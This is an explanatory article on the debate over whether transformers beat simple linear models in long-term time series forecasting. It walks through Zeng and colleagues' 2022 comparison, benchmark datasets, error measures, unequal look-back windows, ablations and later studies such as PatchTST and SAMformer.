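# Simple linear models against transformers in time series forecasting, and what the dispute teaches about judging AI results

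## The forecasting task, the models and how they are scored

Time series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from its past ones. Grid operators use it to forecast electricity demand, and health agencies use it to forecast influenza. The methods range from rules of thumb ("tomorrow will be like today") through statistical models that date from the 1970s to neural networks with millions of parameters. Around 2019, machine-learning researchers began to adapt the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to forecasts hundreds of steps long, and over the next three years they reported lower errors with each new version. Then Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, ran a single layer of weighted sums on the same benchmarks and got better results than the leading transformers. The dispute that followed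 was about both the transformers and the tests, and it bears on how far to trust reports of falling errors.

### The task

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals. A multivariate series records several quantities, called variates, at the same moments. For example, the Electricity dataset holds the hourly consumption of 321 customers. A forecaster receives the last L time steps, called the look-back window, and predicts the next T, called the horizon. With hourly data, L = 96 and T = 720 means predicting the next thirty days from the past four.

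To test a forecasting model, researchers split the record into three consecutive periods. They fit the model on the oldest, the training period, and use the next, the validation period, to guide choices such as when to stop training. The published score comes from the most recent, the test period. *Autoformer* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) split some datasets 6:2:2 and the rest 7:1:2. The periods have to be in chronological order. If researchers picked test hours at random, noon might be in the test set with eleven and one o'clock in the training set, and filling that gap is much easier than forecasting.

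A model can forecast T steps ahead in two ways. Iterated forecasting predicts one step, feeds the prediction back in as input, and repeats. Direct forecasting predicts all T steps at once. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and grows by 10% a step, so the next three values are 110, 121 and 133.1. An iterated forecaster that has learned 12% growth predicts 112, 125.4 and 140.5. Its error grows from 2 to 4.4 to 7.4 because each step starts from the previous error and adds a new one. A direct forecaster learns a separate rule for each distance. If its estimate of total growth is two percentage points too high at each distance, it predicts 112, 123 and 135.1, and the error stays at 2. A real direct forecaster's errors may be less even, but the error in one prediction is not fed into the next. Zeng and colleagues write that iterated predictions vary less and work well when the horizon is short and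 the one-step model is accurate, while direct predictions are better when T is large or a good one-step model is hard to get.

### Self-attention and three transformers

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for translation. Its central operation is self-attention. For every position in a sequence (a word, or here a time step) the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query of one position against the keys of all positions, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

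Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Through training, a network can learn to give eight o'clock yesterday a large weight when it computes the output for eight o'clock this morning.

Self-attention computes each output as a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on what the positions contain and not on their order. On its own, it therefore turns the rising run 5, 7, 9 and the falling run 9, 7, 5 into the same three outputs, in reverse order. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a positional encoding to each input, a pattern of sine and cosine values that differs from position to position. Zeng and colleagues argue that this preserves only part of the order information. They also argue that the loss matters more for numbers than for language,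 because a sentence often keeps its meaning after some reordering, while most of the information in a series of meter readings is in the order.

Self-attention also requires much more computation as the number of time steps grows, because it compares every position with every other. That makes 9,216 comparisons for 96 time steps and 518,400 for 720. The first of the three main models in this dispute was designed to address this problem.

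In *Informer*, which won a best paper award at the AAAI conference in 2021, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observed that most queries spread their weights almost evenly, so their output is close to a plain average. Informer computes full attention only for the queries with the most uneven weights, about 23 out of 96 at the default setting. It also halves the length of the sequence after an attention layer, which the paper calls distilling. The third change is a direct forecast, in which the last part of the network receives recent known values followed by zeros in place of the unknown ones, and fills in the whole horizon in one pass. When the team put step-by-step prediction back in on one dataset, the mean squared error hardly changed at a horizon of 336 steps (0.201 against 0.207 for the one-pass version) but nearly doubled at 480 (0.392 against 0.198).

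Autoformer splits a series into a trend and a seasonal part, a method borrowed from classical statistics. A moving average gives the trend, and subtracting it from the series leaves the seasonal part. Forecasters had long done this before modelling, but Wu and colleagues built it into the layers of the network, so the network repeats the separation as it builds the forecast. They also replaced self-attention with a mechanism called Auto-Correlation. It measures how well the series matches a copy of itself shifted by each possible lag, picks the few lags with the best match, and averages the shifted copies, with more weight on the better matches. On hourly traffic data, the model selected lags of 24 and 168 hours, which correspond to one day and one week.

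In *FEDformer*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2022) kept the decomposition but used several moving averages of different widths, mixed in proportions that depend on the data. The model works mainly on frequencies instead of time steps. A Fourier transform rewrites the series as a sum of waves, and the network keeps a random selection of fast and slow ones, 64 by default. The team included fast waves, which are more usually dropped, because they worried about losing sudden changes that follow important events. Because the number of waves is fixed, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the series.

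Autoformer's reported average error was 38% below the previous best, and FEDformer's was 14.8% below Autoformer's. On the Electricity dataset at a horizon of 96 steps, the mean squared error was 0.274 for Informer, 0.201 for Autoformer and 0.193 for the Fourier version of FEDformer. All three models are still used as points of comparison, for example in *FourStat*, a November 2026 paper on detecting anomalies in time series.

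### Linear and naive forecasts

The linear forecaster in the dispute is a single multiplication:

prediction = W × (the past L values)

W is a matrix with T rows and L columns, and each row holds the weights used to compute one future step as a weighted sum of the L past values. Zeng and colleagues used the same W for every variate and ignored relations between variates. At L = 96 and T = 720, the matrix has 69,120 weights, while FEDformer has about 20.7 million parameters.

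Two even simpler methods need no training. The naive forecast repeats the last value. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season ago, so the forecast for next January is last January's value. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* notes that the seasonal naive forecast is optimal if each value equals the one a season earlier plus random noise.

The naive and seasonal naive forecasts are both special cases of the linear forecaster. For example, the series 10, 14, 11, 15, 12, 16 alternates between low and high values and rises slowly, with a season of two steps. The task is to predict the last two values from the first four. A matrix W with the rows (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1) gives the naive forecast, 15 and 15. The rows (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) give the seasonal naive forecast, 11 and 15. With the rows (−1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 2), the linear forecaster adds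 the change between the last two seasons to the latest season's values and correctly predicts 12 and 16.

### Measures of error

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares. Lower is better for both. The naive forecast above misses by 3 and by 1, so its MAE is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and its MSE is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Because of the squaring, the miss of 3 accounts for nine tenths of the MSE. The benchmark papers normalise their data first, so their errors have no physical unit.

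Neither number shows whether an error is large for its series. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2005) found that many of the usual measures fail in common situations, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the standard for comparisons across series. MASE divides the MAE by the average error of a one-step naive forecast on the training data. For the training values 10, 14, 11 and 15, the naive errors are 4, 3 and 4, which average 3.67. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* also describes a seasonal variant, which divides by the average error of the seasonal naive forecast instead. Both of those errors are 1 here, so the divisor is 1. The table adds an invented model that predicts 13 and 14.

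| Forecast | Predicted values | MAE | MSE | MASE, naive divisor | MASE, seasonal divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 15, 15 | 2 | 5 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Invented model | 13, 14 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| Seasonal naive | 11, 15 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.0 |

A MASE below one means that the forecast had a smaller error than the naive forecast averaged on the training data. The naive forecast does not score exactly one, because the divisor comes from an earlier period. The invented model looks good with the first divisor, at 0.41, but with the second its error is one and a half times that of copying the last season.

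### The benchmark datasets

Most of the dispute took place on nine public datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Variates | Time steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | load and oil temperature of electricity transformers, 2016–2018 | 7 each | 17,420 each | 1 hour |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | the same measurements at a finer interval | 7 each | 69,680 each | 15 minutes |
| Electricity | consumption of 321 customers, 2012–2014 | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour |
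| Traffic | road occupancy on San Francisco freeways, 2015–2016 | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour |
| Weather | temperature, humidity and other indicators in Germany, 2020 | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes |
| Exchange-Rate | exchange rates of eight countries, 1990–2016 | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day |
| ILI | patients with influenza-like illness in the United States, 2002–2021 | 7 | 966 | 1 week |

(The transformers in the ETT sets are pieces of grid equipment and have nothing to do with the neural network.)

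*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) traces the standard test procedure, with its fixed datasets, fixed horizons and average MSE and MAE, to Informer. Later papers changed the details slightly. Informer's own tests used horizons from 24 to 960 steps, and its "Weather" data came from nearly 1,600 places in the United States, so its Weather scores cannot be compared with later ones. Autoformer and FEDformer used horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps with a look-back window of 96. For the much shorter ILI series, they used horizons of 24 to 60 weeks and a window of 36 weeks. A horizon of 720 steps covers five days of weather, thirty days of traffic or 720 days of exchange rates, so the same number of steps can mean very different tasks.

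### Comparing methods

A new method's *baseline* is the method it has to beat. FEDformer's main baseline was Autoformer, which then held the best scores on all six benchmarks in the comparison. A baseline is *weak* if a known alternative, either needing less compute or better tuned, would have done better. When the invented model above beats the naive forecast on a series with an obvious season, it beats a weak baseline. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) reports the same problem in papers at top AI venues, some of them prize winners, which test long-term forecasts of seasonal series against non-seasonal models. *FreDo*, which appeared in May 2022, showed that a baseline that used only periodicity performed about as well as a leading transformer on various datasets.

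An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a model to see whether that part matters. In the FEDformer paper, Zhou and colleagues replaced Autoformer's self-attention substitute with their frequency block and kept the rest of its attention components. This variant improved on Autoformer in 10 of 16 comparisons, and the full FEDformer did so in all 16. Every variant in this experiment replaces one elaborate block with another, and none uses a trivial block in the same place, so the experiment cannot show that the model needs an elaborate one.

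*Hyperparameter tuning* is the search for good values of settings that are fixed before training, such as the learning rate, the model size or the look-back window. A researcher might try look-back windows of L = 96, 192 and 336 and keep the one with the lowest validation error. If one method gets a hundred such trials and the other runs on default settings, the difference in their scores reflects the extra tuning as well as the methods' designs.

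*Leakage* occurs when a model, or the choice of model, depends on information that would not be available in real use. One example is choosing L by the error on the test period, because that error can't be known when the forecast is made. *Contamination* is leakage in which the training data include test data, for example when a developer trains a network on a large public collection that includes Electricity and then reports its error on Electricity.

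Beating a baseline does not by itself show progress. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask about the small margins that now separate entries on these benchmarks: "When a model reduces MSE by 0.003, what has truly improved?" The model may have learned more about how such series behave. But it may also just fit nine particular datasets better, have been tuned more, or have been compared with a poorly chosen baseline, and we can't tell which from the error figure alone.

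## The 2022 comparison of linear models with transformers

Zeng and colleagues suspected that the transformers had beaten weak baselines. They said that every non-transformer method in the earlier papers made iterated forecasts, while the transformers made direct ones, so much of the transformers' lead might have come from direct forecasting rather than attention. To test this, they built about the simplest direct forecaster possible, a single linear layer, and ran it on all nine benchmark datasets.

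They posted the paper in May 2022 with one linear model, DLinear. In August they added two more, Linear and NLinear, according to the project's code page, *LTSF-Linear*. Some of DLinear's scores changed slightly at the same time. The AAAI conference accepted the paper that November. The scores below come from the expanded version.

### Three linear models

Linear multiplies the past L values by one matrix W.

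DLinear (the D is for decomposition) first splits those values into a trend and a remainder, using a moving average over 25 steps, the same width as in Autoformer. One linear layer makes a forecast from the trend, another makes one from the remainder, and the model adds the two. On hourly data, 25 steps is just over a day, so the average smooths out most of the daily cycle, which ends up in the remainder. A moving average is a weighted sum, so DLinear's forecast is still a weighted sum of past values. The split can change which weights training finds, but it doesn't widen the range of forecasts the model can make.

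NLinear (N for normalisation) subtracts the last value from the whole window, applies a linear layer, and adds the last value back. This helps when the test period sits at a different level from the training period. Suppose the window has two values, 10 and 12, and the weights for the next step are 0.5 and 0.4. Linear predicts 9.8. If the whole series moves up by 100, Linear predicts 99.8, only 90 more. NLinear with the same weights turns the original window into −2 and 0, gets −1 from the linear layer, and predicts 11. After the move it predicts 111. The team found clear shifts of this kind in ETTh1, ETTh2 and ILI. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 720 steps, the mean squared error was 0.698 for Linear and 0.394 for NLinear.

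### The scores

The comparison included the naive forecast and five transformers: Informer, Autoformer, FEDformer, and two others that skip part of the attention computation, LogTrans and Pyraformer. FEDformer was the strongest transformer in most cases. The table gives the mean squared error at the shortest horizon, which is 24 weeks for ILI and 96 steps for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Linear | NLinear | DLinear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Last value repeated |
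|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.201 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.266 | 0.259 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.082 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| ILI | 1.947 | 1.683 | 2.215 | 3.228 | 3.483 | 6.587 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.449 | 1.295 |
| ETTh2 | 0.288 | 0.277 | 0.289 | 0.346 | 0.358 | 0.432 |
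| ETTm1 | 0.308 | 0.306 | 0.299 | 0.379 | 0.505 | 1.214 |
| ETTm2 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.255 | 0.266 |

The best linear error was 27% below FEDformer's on Electricity and 30% below it on Traffic. On ETTh1 the two were nearly equal, at 0.374 and 0.376. At 720 steps, the linear lead had shrunk to 17% on Electricity but grown to 13% on ETTh1.

The paper compares linear models with transformers on nine datasets at four horizons each, and reports that the linear models improved on the transformers in all 36 cases. Each reported improvement compares the lowest error among three linear models with the lowest transformer error. This favours the linear side, because nobody could know in advance which of the three would do best on the test period. It mostly affects the size of the margins, since NLinear alone had a lower mean squared error than every transformer in all 36 cases (leaving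 aside a misprint discussed below), DLinear in 35 and Linear in 33. For exchange rates at 720 steps, for example, the paper reports DLinear's improvement of 46%, while NLinear's would have been 14%.

These results fit the suspicion about direct forecasting but do not quite test it, because the comparison has no iterated version of the linear model to show how much accuracy iterating would lose. Informer's own test of step-by-step prediction had given mixed results. Predicting every step directly is clearly not enough by itself, since repeating the last value also does that, and its error on Electricity was 1.588. The scores do show that a direct forecaster without attention could match or beat the published transformers, which removes the main reason for crediting attention with their lead over older methods.

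### Repeating the last value

On the Exchange-Rate dataset, simply repeating the last value, which needs no training, beat the transformers. At 96 days, its error was 0.081, against 0.148 for FEDformer and 0.847 for Informer. Its error was 45% lower than FEDformer's at 96 days and 31% lower at 720 days. Zeng and colleagues think the transformers had fitted sudden, random changes in the training data and then predicted trends that did not exist.

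Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* why the naive forecast is so hard to beat on exchange rates. In an efficient market, today's price is the best prediction of tomorrow's, and they cite a review which argues that this forecast is the toughest benchmark for exchange rates. They left the exchange-rate dataset out of their own tests. DLinear tied with the naive forecast at 96 and 336 days, and had lower error at 192 (0.157 against 0.167) and 720 (0.643 against 0.823). Most of its large lead over FEDformer on this dataset therefore reflects how badly FEDformer did, and is poor evidence that DLinear had learned much about currencies.

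Exchange rates are an unusual case, but the naive forecast did surprisingly well elsewhere too. On ETTh2 at 96 steps, its error was 0.432 and Informer's was 3.755. At every horizon on Weather, FEDformer had the lower mean squared error, but the naive forecast had the lower mean absolute error (0.254 against 0.296 at 96 steps). Squared error gives large misses more weight, so whether FEDformer beats a forecast of no change depends on how much large misses matter.

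For Electricity and Traffic, repeating one hour's value for days is a very weak baseline, so its scores of 1.588 and 2.723 mean little. The paper does not include the seasonal naive forecast, which would have been the natural choice for those datasets.

### Cost

Zeng and colleagues also measured the computing resources each model needs to run, using the Electricity data with a look-back window of 96 steps and a horizon of 720. The "unmodified transformer" in the table is the original design, except that it produces the whole forecast at once instead of step by step.

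| Model | Parameters | Time per prediction | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 139.7 thousand | 0.4 ms | 687 MiB |
| Unmodified transformer | 13.6 million | 26.8 ms | 6,091 MiB |
| Informer | 14.4 million | 49.3 ms | 3,869 MiB |
| Autoformer | 14.9 million | 164.1 ms | 7,607 MiB |
| FEDformer | 20.7 million | 40.5 ms | 4,143 MiB |
| Pyraformer | 241.4 million | 3.4 ms | 7,017 MiB |

Nearly all of Pyraformer's parameters are in its last layer, which is itself linear. DLinear's parameter count is the sum of two matrices of 720 × 96 weights and two sets of 720 constants. This understates the size of the DLinear models behind the accuracy scores, which use a window of 336 steps and need about 485 thousand parameters. That is still about one forty-third of FEDformer's count.

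The table also shows that Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer took longer to make a prediction than the original transformer, although they were designed to need less computation on long sequences. Informer and FEDformer did save memory. The theoretical savings in computation grow with the length of the sequence, and at these lengths the extra components seem to have added more time than the more efficient attention saved.

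### Unequal look-back windows

The most serious objection to the main comparison is that the linear models received the past 336 time steps as input and the transformers only 96. On hourly data that is two weeks against four days, so only the linear models' input included the same hour on the same weekday a week earlier. On the influenza dataset, ILI, the linear models received 104 weeks, or two years, and the transformers 36 weeks, according to Nie and colleagues.

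Part of the linear models' lead disappears when every model gets the same input window. *TimesNet* (2022), which introduced a different kind of forecasting network, gave every model 96 steps, which later became a handicap for DLinear. At a horizon of 96, DLinear's error was 0.197 on Electricity and 0.386 on ETTh1, against 0.193 and 0.376 for FEDformer. Zeng and colleagues also used a 96-step window in a side experiment that simplified Informer step by step. Linear had an error of 0.400 on ETTh1 and was behind FEDformer's published scores at all four horizons. On Exchange-Rate, Linear was still well ahead, at 0.084 against 0.148. The 27% lead on Electricity, probably the most quotable number in Zeng and colleagues' paper, therefore depends on the longer window.

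Zeng and colleagues explain in their appendix why they gave the linear models and the transformers different window lengths. They write that linear models underfit when the window is short and transformers tend to overfit when it is long, so they compared each type near its best. They had tried windows from 24 to 720 steps on the hourly datasets. As the window grew, the linear models' errors fell on most datasets, while the transformers' errors mostly fluctuated or rose.

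If this defence is right, the transformers should still lose when each is given its best window. Nie and colleagues ran this check because they were proposing a new transformer and wanted strong baselines. They re-ran FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with six different windows and kept the best result for each dataset and horizon. This favours the transformers, which get six attempts at each task. Even so, FEDformer's error at a horizon of 96 fell only from 0.193 to 0.186 on Electricity and from 0.587 to 0.576 on Traffic. It fell further on ETTm1, from 0.379 to 0.326, which cuts the linear lead from 21% to 8%. NLinear's published errors are still lower than the transformers' improved scores in all 32 comparisons on the eight datasets that Nie and colleagues used, while DLinear's are higher than FEDformer's in three.

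That seems enough to accept the defence for these three transformers. The linear models won because they could use two weeks of history and the transformers, as published, could not. This is a real advantage for someone who forecasts electricity demand and has years of records, and the comparison at 96 steps would hide it.

The defence does not extend to transformers in general. Zeng and colleagues used the models' default settings, which suited a 96-step window. A network that overfits a 336-step window with those settings might not do so if it were smaller, had a different learning rate or used stronger regularisation (measures that discourage a network from fitting noise). Varying the window alone can't rule that out. Nie and colleagues' own transformer improved with a longer window, and its error on Traffic fell from 0.477 with 96 steps to 0.367 with 336.

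### Copied scores and default settings

Zeng and colleagues ran the linear models, the naive forecast and Pyraformer themselves, but copied the scores of FEDformer, Autoformer, Informer and LogTrans from the FEDformer paper. Because they copied these scores, nobody can accuse them of running those models badly. But copying also mixes results from different code and different random starting points, and the main table doesn't show how much a score varies from one run to the next.

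Other experiments in the paper give some idea of how much these errors vary. For one on shuffled inputs, the team trained the transformers themselves and first recorded their errors on the unshuffled data, averaged over five runs. On Exchange-Rate at 96 days, Autoformer's error was 0.152, compared with a copied score of 0.197, and FEDformer's was 0.161, compared with 0.148. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, Informer's error was 2.720, compared with a copied score of 1.181. Given differences this large, the gap of 0.002 on ETTh1 is meaningless, and that result is a tie. The linear model's lead on Traffic is much safer. FEDformer's error there was 0.587 in the copied score, 0.597 in another of the team's experiments and 0.576 in Nie and colleagues' re-run, all far above the linear model's 0.410.

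FEDformer also comes in two versions, one based on Fourier transforms and one on wavelets (short, localised waves). Zeng and colleagues used only the Fourier version, as the more accurate of the two, but the wavelet version was more accurate on some tasks. *Does Long-Term Series Forecasting Need Complex Attention and Extra Long Inputs?* (2023) lists the better version's result for each task. It gives FEDformer an error of 2.203 for ILI at 24 weeks, where Zeng and colleagues have 3.228. With the lower figure, NLinear's lead in that row falls from 48% to 24%, and DLinear, at 2.215, is marginally behind FEDformer. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared the best of three linear models with only one of FEDformer's two versions. The overall ranking still holds, but some of the larger percentages in their paper are too high.

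### The claim to win "in all cases"

According to the abstract, the linear models beat the transformers "in all cases". One number in the preprint's main table appears to contradict this, a mean squared error of 1.420 for Pyraformer on ILI at 24 weeks, which is lower than any linear model's.

The number must be a misprint, because a mean squared error can never be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error. (For errors of 3 and 1, the two numbers are 5 and 4.) The same row gives Pyraformer a mean absolute error of 2.012, so its mean squared error must be at least 4.05. Part of the Pyraformer column seems to have slipped down by one row. If so, 1.420 belongs to the row above, Weather at 720 steps, and the correct value for ILI is 7.394. Moving the numbers back gives Pyraformer an average of 0.946 on Weather, exactly the average that *TimesNet* reports. The preprint's improvement figure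 for the ILI row, 47.86%, is also NLinear's improvement over FEDformer, not over the 1.420. Nie and colleagues nevertheless copied the misprint into their own table.

Zeng and colleagues kept the words "in all cases" in the conference version, published in June 2023. That claim is accurate for the main table if one picks the best linear model for each comparison or always uses NLinear. But in the preprint's appendix, where the team forecast a single variable of each ETT dataset from its own past values, a transformer had the lowest error in three of 16 comparisons. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, for example, LogTrans had an error of 0.218 and NLinear 0.225.

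### How far the result reaches

Zeng and colleagues' conclusion is narrower than their paper's title might suggest. They call the ability of transformers to model time "exaggerated, at least for the existing LTSF benchmarks" (LTSF is long-term time series forecasting). The evidence supports that claim, since five published transformers, with the settings their authors had chosen, did no better on nine standard datasets than a model that can be written as a single matrix, and usually did worse. Those benchmark scores therefore could not be used as proof that forecasting needs attention.

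The comparison does not show that attention is useless for forecasting. Each of the five transformers combines attention with many other choices, such as how it encodes the time of day and whether it mixes the variates together, so their poor results do not identify which part is at fault. Zeng and colleagues tried to narrow this down with the shuffling and simplification experiments. The datasets also limit the result. The paper suggests that long-term forecasting is only feasible when a series has a fairly clear trend and cycle, which a linear model can already extract. It also acknowledges that a one-layer linear model has trouble with change points, where a series abruptly changes behavior, so a benchmark with many of these could give a different result.

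Transformers might also need more data than these benchmarks contain. Zeng and colleagues tested this on Traffic by shortening the training period from about 12,300 hours to 8,760, or one year. The errors of FEDformer and Autoformer fell in seven of eight cases, and the team concluded that the amount of training data was not limiting the two models. But removing 29% of the training data from one dataset is little evidence of what a transformer could learn from thousands of times as much.

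## Experiments that remove or scramble parts of the models

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Informer step by step and scrambled the inputs of several trained models to find out which part of the transformers was at fault. Other teams have since run similar experiments on newer transformers and on forecasters built around language models.

### Reducing Informer to a linear model

Zeng and colleagues turned Informer into a linear model in three steps, using a look-back window of 96 steps throughout. First they replaced each self-attention layer with a linear layer, whose weights stay the same whatever the window contains. Then they removed the feed-forward layers (small networks that process each position separately) and other extras. This left one linear layer and the embedding, which turns each time step into a longer list of numbers and adds information about its position and date.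 Finally they removed the embedding. The table gives the mean squared error at the shortest and longest horizons.

| Version | Exchange-Rate, 96 | Exchange-Rate, 720 | ETTh1, 96 | ETTh1, 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 0.847 | 2.478 | 0.865 | 1.181 |
| Attention replaced by linear layers | 1.003 | 2.102 | 0.613 | 0.902 |
| Embedding and one linear layer | 0.173 | 2.026 | 0.454 | 1.051 |
| One linear layer | 0.084 | 0.763 | 0.400 | 0.515 |

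Across all four horizons, replacing attention lowered the error in seven of eight cases. The exception is Exchange-Rate at 96 days, where the error rose by 18% from Informer's score of 0.847. But the team copied that score, and its own run of Informer gave 0.952. The rise from 0.952 is only 5%.

Informer clearly did not need its attention on these two datasets, but attention may not have been its main problem. On Exchange-Rate at 96 days, nearly all of the improvement came from dropping the feed-forward layers and extras, and at 720 days most of it came from dropping the embedding. How much each removal helped also depends on the order of removal, and the team did not test Informer with its attention intact and its embedding removed. Exchange-Rate is an awkward dataset for this purpose because even the final model did no better than repeating the last value. Each simplification may have helped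 just by bringing the forecast closer to "no change". Informer was also one of the weaker transformers, and Zeng and colleagues did not reduce FEDformer in the same way.

### Scrambling the input

A model that uses the order of its inputs should do worse when the inputs are out of order. Zeng and colleagues tried two kinds of scrambling: shuffling the whole window at random, and swapping its first and second halves. The table shows the average change in mean squared error over four horizons. (The paper's averages for Informer on the two datasets seem to have changed places, so the figures here follow the individual errors.)

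| Model | Exchange-Rate, shuffled | Exchange-Rate, halves swapped | ETTh1, shuffled | ETTh1, halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +27% | +47% | +81% | +5% |
| FEDformer | 0% | 0% | +73% | +3% |
| Autoformer | 0% | +1% | +57% | 0% |
| Informer | +2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The team must have scrambled the inputs after training, because a linear model trained on swapped windows could rearrange its weights to match, with no loss of accuracy. The experiment therefore measures how much a trained model depends on input order, not whether it could learn to forecast without it.

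Zeng and colleagues conclude that the transformers preserve temporal order poorly. The Exchange-Rate results are consistent with that, but they have another explanation. The most useful ordering information in exchange rates is which value came last, and the transformers failed to use it even when the inputs were in order. Their forecasts were already so poor that shuffling the inputs could not make them much worse. At 96 days, the linear model had an error of 0.133 with shuffled inputs, still lower than FEDformer's 0.161 with intact ones.

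The ETTh1 results count against the general claim. Shuffling would not change the forecasts of a model that ignored order, but at 96 hours it doubled FEDformer's error, from 0.376 to 0.753, and raised the linear model's from 0.395 to 0.824. FEDformer therefore depended on order almost as much as the linear model did, on a dataset with a clear daily cycle. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to components that FEDformer and Autoformer borrow from classical time series analysis. They may be right, but then the claim applies to plain self-attention, not to forecasting transformers as a class. Informer fits the claim better, since its error hardly changed on either dataset. But its error on ETTh1 at 96 hours was already 0.974 before shuffling, so it too had little accuracy to lose.

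Swapping the halves of the input barely reduced accuracy on ETTh1, even for the linear model. This is probably because the swap moves every value by a whole number of days (two days for a 96-hour window), which preserves the daily cycle.

In another test, the team forecast the same 720 hours twice, once from the 96 hours just before them and once from the 96 hours before those. Without the latest four days, FEDformer's error rose only from 0.251 to 0.265 on Electricity and from 0.631 to 0.645 on Traffic. Autoformer's error rose from 0.255 to 0.287 on Electricity and stayed about the same on Traffic. Zeng and colleagues think that long-term forecasts depend mostly on trend and cycle, which the older window also contains. But they did not test a linear model this way, so the result may reflect the datasets more than the transformers. The training-size test on Traffic also left out a linear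 model. The team suggests that training on less data helped in that test because one whole year shows clearer patterns than a longer record that includes part of another year.

### Parts that cover for each other

Removing a part and seeing no change does not prove that the part did nothing, because another part may have compensated for its loss. Zeng and colleagues' results include an example. Autoformer's embedding can include both a position code and a timestamp (hour, weekday and so on). On Traffic at 720 steps, the model's error was 0.638 with both, 0.660 without the position code, 0.769 without the timestamp, and 1.300 with neither. Removing both raised the error by 0.662, while the increases from removing each one separately add up to only 0.153. A test that removed only the position code would have made it look nearly useless.

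In the same experiment, the effect of removing embeddings depended on the dataset. On ETTh1, removing Informer's whole embedding improved its forecasts, though the stepwise reduction had already removed its attention. On Traffic, removing only the position code from the complete Informer raised the error from 0.719 to 1.035 at 96 steps.

Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, found a similar substitution in PatchTST, Nie and colleagues' transformer, which treats short runs of time steps as single units called patches. They set the position codes to zero in a trained PatchTST and in a trained vision transformer, an image classifier with nearly the same architecture. The classifier's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 32.4%, while PatchTST's error stayed at 0.142. PatchTST ends in a linear layer with separate weights for each patch, so that layer can still treat patches differently according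 to their position. The unchanged error therefore means that the attention layers are not where PatchTST uses the order of the patches. Its forecasts can still depend on that order through the final layer.

### Attention in newer transformers

Liang and colleagues also replaced the attention weights in PatchTST and in iTransformer, which applies attention across variates instead of across time. One replacement set all the weights to zero, but this also disables the layers that compute queries, keys and values, which leaves a much smaller model. They therefore tried others. In one, each position attends only to itself, which keeps more of the network in use but blocks any exchange between positions. In another, every position gets an equal weight. On most datasets, none of the replacements made much difference. Zero attention raised the error slightly on Electricity and Traffic, but equal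 weights did not. On those two datasets, some mixing of information therefore seems to help, even though the choice of weights hardly matters.

One explanation is that the benchmarks don't require attention. To check, Liang and colleagues built an artificial series in which attention should be useful, a sine wave with a triangular bump in every cycle. The height of each bump depends only on the height of the previous one, so a good forecaster would find the latest bump and apply the rule. PatchTST did not learn the rule, and its attention gave the bumps very little weight. The easy benchmarks therefore can't be the whole explanation, because attention also failed on a task that suits it, at least in this model with this training. Liang and colleagues blame the embedding, which they think represents the patches too crudely for attention to compare them.

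### A transformer that fails to train

Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *SAMformer*, traced part of the trouble to the training method. They generated data from a linear rule, Y = XW + noise, with seven variates, 512 past steps and 96 future ones. Then they trained a very small transformer on 10,000 examples:

forecast = (X + A(X) X W₁ W₂) W

A(X) holds the attention weights across variates, and W₁, W₂ and W are learned matrices. This network can represent the right answer exactly, because if W₁ or W₂ is zero, the attention term vanishes, leaving the linear model XW. Yet it fitted the training data and did badly on new examples. When Ilbert and colleagues froze the attention part at its random starting values and trained only W, the errors on new data fell. The frozen version has only 2% fewer trainable parameters, so they argue that the problem is the difficulty of training attention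 rather than the size of the network.

They found that training had settled in a "sharp" minimum, a set of weights where the training error is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. Such solutions often generalise poorly. The remedy they tried, sharpness-aware minimisation, replaces the usual goal of a low training loss with

minimise over w: the maximum of Loss(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ < ρ

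The loss has to be low for all weights within a distance ρ of w. With this change, the same small transformer recovered the linear rule almost perfectly.

On eight of the standard benchmarks, the new training method cut the transformer's mean squared error by 17% overall. At 96 steps on ETTh1, the error fell from 0.509 to 0.381, and its standard deviation over five random starts fell from 0.031 to 0.003. Much of that transformer's failure therefore came from its training rather than its architecture. But some of the gain was unrelated to attention, because the same method also improved TSMixer, which has no attention, by almost 10%.

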